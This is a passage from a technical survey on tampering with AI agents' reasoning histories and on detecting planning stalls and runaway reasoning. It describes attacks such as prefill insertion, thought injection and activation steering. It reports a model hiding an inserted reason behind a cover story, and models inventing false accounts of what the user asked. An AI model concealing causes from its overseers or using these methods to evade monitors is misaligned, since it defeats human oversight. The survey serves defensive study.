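A model that never reports an edit scores 50% accuracy. A model that scores 60% might catch 20% of edits with no false alarms, or catch 80% but also flag 60% of intact chains. An operator could act on the first model's reports but would soon ignore the second's. Napa and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show which kind of model they tested.

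The rainforest sentence is also much easier to spot than anything a competent attacker would write. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with one that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, every model's accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than always answering "no". The models must have flagged intact chains more often than edited ones, or sometimes failed to give a usable verdict.

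Models found it even harder to locate the edit, unless the edit was absurd. The researchers told them that one step had changed and what kind of change it was. On the mixed-subject questions, the models located the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. These rare successes relied on clues in the text. For example, Kimi noticed that a chain working through answer options A to I had skipped H.

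### Does a model know its own reasoning?

Models might catch edits because they recognise their own way of reasoning, or because they can spot odd reasoning by anyone. To separate these explanations, Napa and colleagues also had each model judge another model's chains, some of which had been edited. On the mixed-subject questions, no model was significantly better at judging its own chains, and some scored slightly higher on other models' chains. With 200 questions, the test could have missed a small advantage, but the results don't suggest a large one.

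The published examples also point to a general ability to spot oddities. Qwen twice caught a chain that the researchers had replaced with another model's. Both times it noticed that the chain mislabelled the answer options, which anyone could find by comparing the chain with the question.

The classifiers that von Recum and colleagues used to recognise paraphrased reasoning did far better, but they were trained on examples of both kinds of text. A model has no such training, and it has to use whatever information its activations contain and then report it in words.

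### Frontier models and false alarms

Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, whose interfaces do not let callers prefill the chain of thought. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked around this restriction for Claude Opus 4.5 by turning off its reasoning and starting its visible answer with a block labelled as thinking. This method imitates tampering with hidden reasoning but may not give the same results.

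They asked about harmless preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster video games, and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the imitation thinking block, the opening of the answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its previous output had come from someone else.

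Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untampered text. Its detection rate was highest in the thinking block. By the formula above, a 35% detection rate with no false alarms gives an accuracy of only 67.5%, so a model with a modest score can still be reliable when it does flag an insertion. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, the model detected 95% of insertions in the thinking block, which suggests that a low detection rate partly reflects how the question is asked.

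Detecting an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. With the thinking block, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the text as foreign. In another 11% of all cases, it did identify the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Further tests suggested that an unfamiliar style mainly helps a model detect an insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly makes it resist.

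On longer agent transcripts, the models' answers depended on much more than who had written the text. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of a set of software repair runs, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. The test harness had also added hidden formatting tags to some messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. A harness that reformats its history could therefore cause false alarms or accidentally reveal an edit.

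The form of the question also matters. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models answered differently depending on whether they were asked if they had intended a response or if someone had tampered with it.

### What models say unasked

All of these rates come from models that researchers had warned or questioned, but a working agent usually gets no such prompt. In early trials without a warning, Napa and colleagues found that models did not comment on oddities in their chains of thought, even when half the chain was missing or another model had written all of it. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues likewise conclude that models rarely show awareness of a tampered history unprompted in ordinary conversation.

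Models sometimes react to an insertion without saying where it came from. One model dismissed an inserted Wikipedia passage as off topic and resumed its puzzle. In a log, this would look like an ordinary change of direction, as would Opus 4.5 returning to its usual preference without comment. An operator who waits for an agent to report tampering will miss both cases.

### Does the explanation name the cause?

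A model that follows an inserted passage may still reveal it when asked about its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for five-item lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there was one item that the model almost always included. They then inserted a passage into the chain of thought with an instruction to leave that item out.

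An "extreme" passage gave hatred of humans as the reason for leaving out Einstein, while a "plausible" one said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Three open models answered each request 100 times without a passage and 100 times with each kind, for 45,000 answers. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

Without a passage, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The table shows the results with a passage. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

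| Model and hint | Left the item out | Gave the inserted reason when asked | Maximum share of changed answers explained by the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 73.6% | 5.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 56.4% | 35.3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 91.9% | 17.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 92.9% | 70.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 92.2% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 86.1% | 14.2% | 16% |

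On average, the three models failed to acknowledge extreme hints in over 90% of cases, though the rate for Qwen3-235B was 82%. For plausible hints, the average failure rate was about 60%.

The last column corrects for the fact that Hao and colleagues count follow-up questions for all 30,000 answers with an inserted passage, including those that kept the item. After a plausible hint, DeepSeek-R1 still listed the expected item in 43.6% of its answers, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If every acknowledgement came from an answer that omitted the item, DeepSeek-R1 named the plausible reason in up to 63% of those answers, rather than the reported 35.3%. The correction makes little difference for extreme hints.

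The standard for acknowledgement was also strict. The model had to restate the inserted reason and present it as its own reason for the omission. A language model judged the explanations by this standard and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 93.6% of a sample of 500. Hao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because vaguely admitting to concerns about an item might not count.

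### Influence is easier to show than concealment

The changed lists are strong evidence that the inserted passage influenced the answers, because only the passage differed. Qwen3-235B left out the expected item in 0.2% of its answers without a passage and in 91.9% with an extreme hint, so the passage must account for nearly all of the latter omissions.

This does not mean that every sentence in a chain of thought matters, since the passages were easy-to-follow, direct instructions about lists with no single correct answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. Finding a suspicious passage in a log therefore does not show that it affected the answer.

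A missing acknowledgement is harder to interpret, because a model can omit the true cause without trying to hide it. When asked why it left Einstein out, the model writes a new explanation, which may sound sensible whether or not the model can identify the cause. If the harness removes old reasoning between turns, the model can no longer read the altered passage. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) found that chains of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer even on realistic prompts with nothing planted in them.

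Hao and colleagues have some direct evidence of concealment. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the hateful reason, wrote in its chain of thought that it could not reveal that reason, and planned a cover story about when Einstein did his main work. In this case, the model could clearly read the earlier passage and chose to give a different reason.

But the researchers had set up the conditions for that behaviour. The system prompt told the model that its thinking was private and the user could not see it without permission. The inserted text also presented the omission as the model's own decision. In a second transcript with the same set-up, the model described the omission as a deliberate way of offering another perspective and did not mention hiding anything. Two selected transcripts can't show how often models plan to conceal a cause.

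Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations with patterns associated with flattery, malice and dishonesty. The strongest correlation on any request was 0.56, for flattery, and the strongest for dishonesty was 0.41. Without a comparison with truthful explanations, these maximums are weak evidence that the model was being deceptive.

In a small case study, researchers put an extreme hint in the user's message, and DeepSeek-R1 told the user that it had left out Abraham Lincoln as instructed. When they put the same hint in the model's chain of thought, it treated the omission as its own decision and gave the user a different reason. An explanation is therefore least reliable when the model mistakes someone else's text for its own.

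Whether a hint influences a model and whether the model acknowledges the hint should be measured separately. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B followed extreme hints about equally often, but the larger model acknowledged them far more often. The post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* similarly reports no correlation between how readily models follow a cue and how often they conceal it when they do.

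### When the request itself seems different

Someone with access to a model's internal activations can mislead it without inserting any text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked models for a haiku on one topic while making them act as if the request were about another. This is an extreme case because the attacker must control the software that runs the model.

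Ou first recorded a model's activations as it prepared to write about a topic such as quarks, and removed the component common to other prompts. The remainder, $v^{(\ell)}$, represents the topic at layer $\ell$ of the network. While the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added it to the activations at the last few positions $t$ of the prompt:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + v^{(\ell)}.$$

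The model then wrote its reasoning and answer without further interference. Ou tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. In 608 runs, with and without warnings, Ou had the model quote its request back. Without a warning, the quotation named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For the four models whose haikus Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

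Warnings barely helped. Ou tried a vague warning that something was wrong, an instruction to reread the request, and a sentence naming the true topic. After each kind of warning, only three or four of 96 haikus were about the true topic alone. But when Ou put the wrong topic in the prompt as ordinary text, naming the true topic made a 7-billion-parameter model switch to it in six of eight cases.

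Some models explained the conflict in their reasoning by falsely claiming that the user had changed their mind. In one chain, the model claimed that the user had first asked about quarks and then corrected the topic to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. Such stories appeared in 29% of 72 warned chains, all from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The other 71% asserted the injected topic without such a story. The two types were hard to tell apart, and a person and a language model agreed on 21 of the 24 chains that both classified.

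The warning in the user's prompt, that something was off and that the user had asked for the true topic, may have encouraged some of these stories. A model that thought the request was about something else could reasonably read the warning as a correction. But such a model would be expected to follow the correction, and the model usually wrote about the injected topic anyway.

In other experiments, models have sometimes noticed an injected concept and reported it as foreign. Ou suggests that those models could compare the concept with an intact request, whereas the injection in Ou's study changed how the model represented the request itself. A model asked to check its work would then check it against the altered version. The models in Ou's study are fairly small and had no special training in reporting their internal states, so larger ones might do better.

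### Reading a chain that someone else could have edited

Suppose an operator finds a line in the town hall agent's chain of thought giving the architect's year of death as 1911, and knows that an outsider could have edited the stored history. The operator can conclude only that the line was in the history when they read it, not that the model wrote it or that the answer depended on it.

The agent's failure to object is also weak evidence that its reasoning was not altered. Suppose someone tampers with 1 run in 100, and the agent, when asked, flags 35% of altered runs and 1% of clean ones. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in a few hundred trials, but that does not rule out a true rate of 1%. In 10,000 runs, the agent would flag 35 of the 100 altered runs and 99 clean ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Among the runs it did not flag, about 0.7% would still be altered,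 compared with 1% of all runs.

The harness can keep a record that shows who wrote the text without relying on the model. It would save each output as it arrived, mark any text it had prefilled, and compare the saved copy with the history before the next request. If the model had written 1914 and the history now contained 1911, the comparison would show the edit and its location. This also works for encrypted reasoning, since the harness can check that a block is unchanged without reading it.

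The record must be stored out of the attacker's reach, so a second copy in the same account would offer little protection. MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes how attackers can use a victim's login tokens or access to the chat interface to edit or delete messages and hide their activity.

If the operator has saved the original text, they can also test whether the edit affected the answer. They can run the model several times from the original history and several times from the altered one, as Hao and colleagues did with and without their passages. If the agent reports 1914 from one and 1911 from the other, the edit changed the answer, whatever explanation the agent gives. For an open model, this test takes only computing time, but a commercial interface may not allow the model to continue from an altered history.

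Like Liu's certificates, this record would not reveal that a year the agent copied from a planted page was false. It also would not show a change to the model's activations. It would show a request for a haiku about a cellphone followed by a haiku about a quark, and someone would have to compare the two to notice that something had gone wrong.

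## Measuring a planning stall from the record of actions

A harness that saves every tool call and its result can use that record to detect planning stalls. Operators can do this even with commercial models whose internal signals they cannot see. The record also shows what an agent did in a particular run, whereas source-code analysis shows only where a loop could occur. Detection is difficult because agents sometimes repeat actions for good reasons and sometimes stall without repeating any.

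### An invented run with two stalls

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that formats dates. Nine of the project's ten tests pass at the start, and that number never changes.

| Turns | What the agent does | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reads a long file in two parts | New text each time |
| 3–5 | Checks three times whether a date library has finished installing | 40%, 80%, finished |
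| 6–10 | Runs the tests five times with the same command | The same error each time, because the program cannot find the library |
| 11–12 | Searches the web for the error twice, in different words | The same page of results |

The library went into the wrong folder, so running the tests again cannot help. The first test run and the first search are sensible because the agent learns something from each. Turns 7 to 10 and turn 12 add nothing. An ideal measure would flag a stall at turn 7 and again at turn 12, but not during the reads or the wait.

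The agent's thoughts follow a different pattern from its actions. It writes almost the same thought before both reads and exactly the same thought before the last two status checks. Before each test run, it gives a new reason to try again, such as that the error may be temporary. Its thoughts before the two searches have the same meaning but hardly any words in common.

### Identical calls

The strictest rule counts consecutive calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at three. AI safety institutes and other government bodies ran two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F, on cybersecurity puzzles. Model E made at least three identical calls in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%.

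The rule flagged these runs, but they may not all be stalls. In Seah and colleagues' example, an agent sent the command "HEAD NORTH" to a running program three times. If the program was a maze or a text adventure, each command may have moved the agent somewhere new.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of five identical calls in a row, which gives short waits more time to finish. Any change in the arguments resets the count, so the rule never flags an agent for reading a file in parts, but it also misses an agent that keeps repeating a search with one word changed each time.

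In the invented run, the three-call rule fires wrongly at turn 5, when the agent is only waiting, and correctly at turn 8. The five-call rule doesn't fire during the wait, but it fires only at turn 10, after four useless test runs. Neither rule fires on the searches.

Sometimes the harness gives the agent a reason to repeat a call. To save space, one version of Fan and colleagues' harness replaced old tool outputs with a note to read the file or run the command again if the agent needed the output. Such a repeat usually won't trigger a rule that counts consecutive repeats, because other calls come in between, but a rule that counts repeats over the whole run may wrongly flag it as a stall.

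Seah and colleagues also counted repeats over whole runs by subtracting the number of distinct calls from the total. Runs with many calls but few distinct ones usually had scores close to zero. But making distinct calls did not guarantee progress. When the researchers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made about 142% more distinct calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

### The same action in the same state

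*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopRoute, a method that checks whether anything relevant has changed since the agent last took the same action. The researchers tested it mainly on Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions in one pass without writing a chain of thought.

Before each action, the harness records a state $k$. In the researchers' text-based games, this includes facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying, and which actions are available. It leaves out the history and the step number, which change even in a loop. If $N(k,a)$ is the number of times the agent has already taken action $a$ in state $k$, the harness intervenes when

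$$N(k,a) \ge 2.$$

The third attempt therefore never runs.

In one task, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. At step 27, it chose to examine the closed microwave for a third time in the same state, and the harness intervened. The agent had opened and closed the door between the first two attempts, so a rule requiring three identical calls in a row would not yet have fired.

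The result depends on which facts count as part of the state. If the state includes the reported percentage, each status check in the invented run happens in a new state. If the percentage is left out, the rule blocks the third check, and the agent never receives the report that the installation has finished. Including too much causes the opposite problem, since every visit to a web page that shows the time could look like a new state. Text-based games make the choice easier because they provide a short list of relevant facts.

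*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a program that monitors coding agents, looks for repeated errors instead of repeated actions. It reduces each error to a standardised version of its first line and checks whether it has appeared before. This can reveal a stall where the agent keeps changing its command but gets the same error. In the invented run, the check fires at turn 7, earlier than either rule for identical calls. Successful runs often contain repeated errors too, so *TokenEconomizer* treats a repeat only as a reason to look more closely.

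### Similar words and similar meaning

The measures so far ignore the agent's thoughts. Jaccard similarity compares two texts by the words they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two thoughts,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The top line counts the words that appear in both thoughts, and the bottom line counts the words that appear in either. Identical thoughts score 100%, and thoughts with no words in common score 0%.

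Suppose the agent writes in turn 1, "Read lines 1 to 200 of the export file to find the function that formats its dates." In turn 2 it writes the same sentence with the numbers 201 and 400. The two thoughts share 13 of their 17 distinct words, a similarity of 76%. Seah and colleagues flagged successive thoughts with a similarity above 75%, so their rule would flag this pair even though the agent is making progress.

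Now suppose the agent writes, "Perhaps other people have had trouble importing this library after installing it," before the first search and, "Someone may have reported the same import error following installation," before the second. The two sentences share only "have", out of 21 distinct words between them, so the similarity is about 5% and the rule misses the reworded idea.

Under this rule, 55.3% of Model E's runs contained repeated thoughts, compared with 3.6% of Model F's. This rule and the identical-call rule often flag different runs, so a harness that used only one would miss many runs that the other flags. At least 26.4% of Model E's runs had repeated thoughts without three identical calls in a row (55.3 − 28.9), and at least 8.8% of Model F's runs had three identical calls in a row without repeated thoughts (12.4 − 3.6).

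An agent can repeat a thought even after it has recognised a dead end. In one run, Model E wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and it tried to use the tool for giving up. The attempt apparently had no effect, and on the next turn Model E wrote the same thing.

A harness can find thoughts that repeat the same idea in different words by comparing embeddings of whole texts rather than single tokens. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close those directions are.

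Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, used this as one of three "stagnation scores". They combined the thought and action from each turn $i$ into a text $u_i$ and compared it with every earlier turn:

$$S_i = \max_{j<i}\; \mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j).$$

Comparing the current turn with all earlier turns, not just the previous one, can reveal a loop that takes several turns to repeat. One score uses cosine similarity, and another uses ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. For the third score, a language model reads the earlier turns and judges whether the current one makes progress.

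The researchers used these scores to compare GPT-4.1 with smaller Qwen3 models trained on its successful runs. The smaller models repeated themselves more, especially in longer runs, and their word-overlap scores sometimes came close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The three scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. All three are automatic, so this does not show that they agree with human judgement. Part of the agreement may also come from run length, because a maximum over all earlier turns can rise just from having more turns to compare. Cao and colleagues recognise that some overlap is harmless and varies between tasks, so they mainly study the difference between the smaller models and GPT-4.1. A live monitor would usually have no second run for comparison. The researchers used the scores to train models to stall less, not to raise alarms during a run.

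### Measures of progress

A harness can also ignore repetition and check whether the agent is getting closer to completing the task. For a coding agent, it could count the tests that pass. The benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) include *The Last Ones*, a simulated cyberattack from the UK AI Security Institute with 32 milestones that a harness could count in the same way.

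A rule might flag a stall after five turns without another passing test. This would work even if the agent kept varying its actions, but in the invented run it would flag a stall at turn 5, before the agent had been able to try anything. Reading a file and installing a library are necessary steps that don't make a test pass, so the threshold has to be longer than the longest period of normal preparation. Many research questions also have no partial result to count, unless the harness lists the required facts beforehand and checks them off.

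Run length is a cruder measure. Seah and colleagues found that failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, failed runs by two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. But the difference varies between kinds of task. Li and colleagues found that failed runs on the plotting library Matplotlib took 45 turns and successful ones 20, while on the documentation tool Sphinx the averages were 36 and 31. They therefore set a separate turn budget for each project:

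$$B = \beta\, Q_p,$$

where $Q_p$ is a high percentile of the lengths of earlier successful runs and $\beta$ is a margin greater than 1. If 90% of successful runs took no more than 30 turns, a margin of 1.5 would give a budget of 45. Exceeding the budget leads to a closer look but does not by itself end the run.

That closer look usually involves another model. *Step-level Optimization* trains a small text classifier to recognise a stall from the latest few thoughts and actions. The classifier uses little enough compute to run after every step, but its input doesn't include the screen, so it might classify five clicks on "next" as a loop even if each click opened a new page. The training labels came from a stronger language model, which labelled each example several times, and the researchers discarded cases where its answers disagreed. The classifier therefore learned to copy that model's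 judgement, mostly on clear cases.

Seah and colleagues also used a language model to look for repeated actions and fixation on one approach. The model flagged much more of both on puzzles that the agents solved less than half the time. A useful measure would show this pattern, but the pattern is not a check against human labels. The researchers also warn that such scans produce false alarms and misses.

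### Which rule fires where

The table applies the rules to the invented run, assuming that the harness records each alarm without stopping the run. The entries for embeddings and for a model's judgement are guesses, because the actual results would depend on the model and the threshold.

| Rule | Reading the file (1–2) | Waiting (3–5) | Failing command (6–10) | Reworded searches (11–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
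| Five identical calls in a row | No | No | Turn 10 | No |
| Three identical calls in a row | No | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | No |
| Third attempt at the same action in the same state | No | No | Turn 8 | No |
| Same first line of an error | No | No | Turn 7 | No |
| Jaccard similarity of successive thoughts above 75% | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | No | No |
| High embedding similarity to any earlier turn | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably turn 12 |
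| No additional test passed in five turns | No | Turn 5 | Every turn | Every turn |
| A model's judgement of progress | Probably not | Probably not | Probably turn 7 or 8 | Probably turn 12 |

The Jaccard rule does worst here. It fires twice while the agent is making progress, and it misses both stalls because the agent keeps giving new reasons for the same command. The Jaccard rule would do better than the rules for identical calls in a run where the agent repeated its thoughts but varied its commands.

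A model's judgement seems to be the best measure, but it is also the most expensive and the hardest to check. TokenEconomizer reduces the cost by running simple rules after every tool call and asking a model only when a rule is triggered.

### When an attacker varies the actions

The rates above come from ordinary tasks, so they do not show how well these measures would detect an attack that deliberately varies an agent's actions. The attacks in earlier sections suggest some likely weaknesses.

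A rule for consecutive identical calls would never detect the loop that the planted note caused in the town hall agent, because each call differs from the one before. LoopRoute's rule would intervene in the third or fourth round, depending on whether the recorded state included facts the agent had learned.

Neither rule would reliably have detected the stall in LoopTrap's longest run, the search for distances between capitals, because the agent kept opening new pages. Checking those pages against a list of the facts needed for the answer would at least have shown that no page had supplied any of those facts.

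A malicious tool can also report false progress. If it reports 10%, 20% and 30% on successive calls, a rule that includes the percentage in the state will count every call as new. A model judging the run would see the same reports, so tests that the harness runs itself are safer here too.

### Reminders, new plans and fresh contexts

The mildest response to a stall is to tell the agent about it. Fan and colleagues' harness adds a reminder after five identical calls. If the calls failed, the reminder is to read the error and try something different. If they succeeded, the reminder is that the agent already has the result and should move on, which would be bad advice for an agent waiting for a slow job.

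The harness ends a run after eight identical failed calls in a row, rather than letting it continue to the 300-step limit. Permission refusals do not count as failures, so if an agent keeps requesting a forbidden command, the harness reminds it but does not end the run early.

Fan and colleagues kept this system on in all 176 experimental settings. Without runs where it was off, the results cannot show how many steps it saved or how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

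They did test a written plan, which the agent updated as it worked and the harness showed it before every turn. This differs from making a new plan after a stall, but the results suggest when planning might help. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the plan cut costs by about 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and 32% for Mistral Medium 3.5. Most of the saving came from less repeated checking after the agents had edited the code. Success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

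The plan had the opposite effect on the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B. It raised the success rate from 13.6% to 25.2% by making runs longer. This model's main problem was stopping too soon. Without the plan, its median run lasted only 5 turns, and 69% of its runs ended without any edit to the code.

Another possible response is to replace the agent's history with a fresh context, which removes the failed attempts that may encourage the model to repeat them. The harness study covers only a related method, in which the harness shortened or summarised older history as the context filled up. This greatly improved success when space was tight, because runs no longer ended when the context overflowed, but it hardly changed how the agents behaved. The harness always kept at least the last two turns word for word, so a loop in progress could continue afterwards.

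### Blocking the action or changing the model

LoopRoute blocks the repeated action instead of relying on the agent to follow a reminder. A language model chooses the next two actions, and then Jev takes over again. If Jev gets stuck later, the language model can step in again.

Yu and colleagues tested this with seven language models on household tasks (ALFWorld), map reading (MapReader) and cooking games (TextWorld). They also tested a version without a language model, which replaced the repeated action with Jev's next choice that had not reached the limit. The table shows success rates. Those for methods that used a language model are averages over the seven models.

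| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with repeated actions blocked | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a language model for two actions after each block | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| A language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Blocking repeats accounted for about half of LoopRoute's improvement on household tasks and about 40% on the other two. The rest came from having a more capable model choose the next actions. An agent can therefore escape some loops by taking almost any other action, but it often needs help choosing a useful one.

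LoopRoute did worse on the cooking games than a language model used throughout, probably because those games include actions that the agent cannot undo. If the agent ruins an ingredient and then gets stuck in a loop, detecting the loop does not restore the ingredient.

LoopRoute reduced the average cost by 71% on household tasks, 31% on map reading and 46% on cooking, compared with using a language model throughout. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a household task cost about 5 cents instead of 46, and the agent still completed every task. But with Qwen3.8-Flash on map reading, LoopRoute cost more than using that model throughout ($0.0055 compared with $0.0038 per task) and took longer.

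LoopRoute never ends a run early, so a false alarm only means that a more expensive model takes two actions. But Jev is a much simpler decision-maker than the reasoning agents discussed so far, and an agent that already runs on the strongest available model has no better one to call.

*Step-level Optimization* applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer. A small model does the routine work, and a stronger one takes over when a classifier detects a stall. A second classifier decides when the stronger model should check whether the work still matches the user's request. This check is necessary because some failed runs ended with the small model marking the task as done, which a stall detector alone could have missed. Compared with using the stronger model throughout, the combined system reduced costs by up to 74.6% and time by up to 45.8%, with similar success rates.

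### Stopping the run

Stopping a run when an alarm goes off saves the most tokens if the run would have failed anyway, but loses the task if it would have succeeded. Li and colleagues examined 60 coding runs without any intervention, of which 50 succeeded. An error recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the successful ones. A harness that stopped at the first repeated error would therefore have ended 36 successful runs to cut short 9 failures, reducing the number of successes from 50 to 14.

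Stopping every run at its first repeated error would have avoided 51% of the total cost, but more than half of that amount was spent on runs that went on to succeed.

Asking a model to review the record should help, but even a fairly good judge would make serious mistakes. If it stopped 8 of the 9 failing runs and only 4 of the 36 successful ones, a third of its stops would still be wrong.

TokenEconomizer therefore warns an agent that seems stuck before ending its run. When a simple rule fires, a model reviews a short record of recent commands, edited files and errors. If the model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the harness summarises the recent attempts and asks the agent for a different approach. The harness ends the run only if the pattern returns and the model again classifies the agent as stuck. Regardless of the model's verdict, the harness also stops very long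 runs in which the agent keeps re-editing files, produces many errors and repeats at least one of them.

TokenEconomizer reduced average costs by 18.4% to 30.9% in tests with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Success rates rose in four of the five combinations of agent and model, and fell by 1.0 percentage point in the fifth. The program also removes unused tools and gives the agent advice from earlier tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of its response to stalls. The success rates also do not rule out wrongly stopped runs, because the other changes may have made up for them.

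How long a harness should wait before stopping a run also depends on the model. Seah and colleagues found that Model E used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder set of puzzles, but doubling the limit produced almost no more successes. Stopping those runs earlier would have made little difference to the results. McFadyen and colleagues tested stronger models and found that larger token budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, and that newer models generally benefited more. A stop rule that suits Model E could therefore end many productive runs by a newer model.

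McFadyen and colleagues used a narrow rule for their own tests, in which agents could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The harness ended a run only when a separate model judged at least three consecutive answers to be equivalent. An agent could otherwise keep searching until it used up its token budget. For the agents that received no feedback on their answers, three equivalent submissions may have meant only that they were sure. Stopping the run in that case loses nothing, because the harness already has the answer.

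## Detecting runaway reasoning while it is being generated

The action log gains no entries while a model is writing a chain of thought, so an operator who wants to stop a runaway chain early has to monitor the reasoning as it is generated. Researchers have built detectors that use the model's activations, its attention, or the text of the reasoning.

### Why a length limit is not enough

A length limit is simpler than any of these methods and will eventually stop any runaway reasoning. But it cannot distinguish runaway reasoning from sound reasoning on a hard problem, because the two overlap in length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, measured both in five open-weight models. On questions that call for some checking, such as graduate-level science, the models averaged between 1,528 and 2,702 tokens. When attacks caused loops, they began after an average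 of 994 tokens for RECUR prompts and 4,447 for missing-premise questions. A limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off many sound answers, while a limit of 5,000 would usually take effect only after a loop had begun.

Wasted reasoning can also be fairly short. GLM-4.7-Flash was asked why a bag of chocolate bars and candied apples weighed 1,937 grams. It soon worked out the correct weight, 2,600 grams, but then kept inventing other readings of the question and reconfirming its result. It finished after 2,583 tokens, slightly fewer than Qwen3.6-27B's average for productive reasoning.

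An attacker can exploit this overlap. Li and colleagues point out that the slow reasoning caused by attacks like OTora can stay within the normal variation for difficult tasks.

### Activations: a running total of warning signs

Duan and colleagues found that a model's activations change before its wording starts to repeat, and they built a detector based on that finding. The detector covers only loops of repeated statements. It excludes repeated digits because a correct calculation may require them.

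For each sentence $i$, the detector averages the activations in the model's last layer into a list of numbers $h_i$ and calculates a score:

$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b.$$

The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training on sentences from inside and outside loops. In the two models they examined, this classifier told the two kinds of sentence apart with 99.8% accuracy. Predicting a loop that has not started yet is harder, and one high score means little. The detector therefore keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"):

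$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal chains. The total rises when a sentence scores above that average and falls when it scores below. It never drops below zero, so a long run of low scores does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

Suppose $r$ is 1, the threshold is 2, and the alarm requires three sentences in a row. Six invented scores give:

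| Sentence | Score $x_i$ | $x_i - r$ | Total $S_i$ | Sentences in a row above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 (alarm) |

The high score at sentence 2 pushes the total over the threshold, but the next sentence brings it back down and the count restarts. Without the three-sentence requirement, the alarm would have gone off at sentence 2.

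Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight reasoning models, using LoopBench questions at a temperature of zero. The alarm came before the loop in 64–76% of looping chains, with an average lead of 1,306–1,872 tokens, or about 37–51 sentences. It also went off in 24–34% of chains that never looped. Removing the requirement for several sentences in a row raised detection to 72–86% and false alarms to 40–62%.

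The false-alarm rate is surprisingly high given that the researchers set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total observed in a separate calibration set of normal chains. With 50 calibration chains, a new chain of the same kind should exceed the highest total only about once in 51 times, even without the extra margin. The test chains may have differed from the calibration chains, or the researchers may have calculated the maximum differently. Either way, an operator would need to recalibrate the detector on their own traffic.

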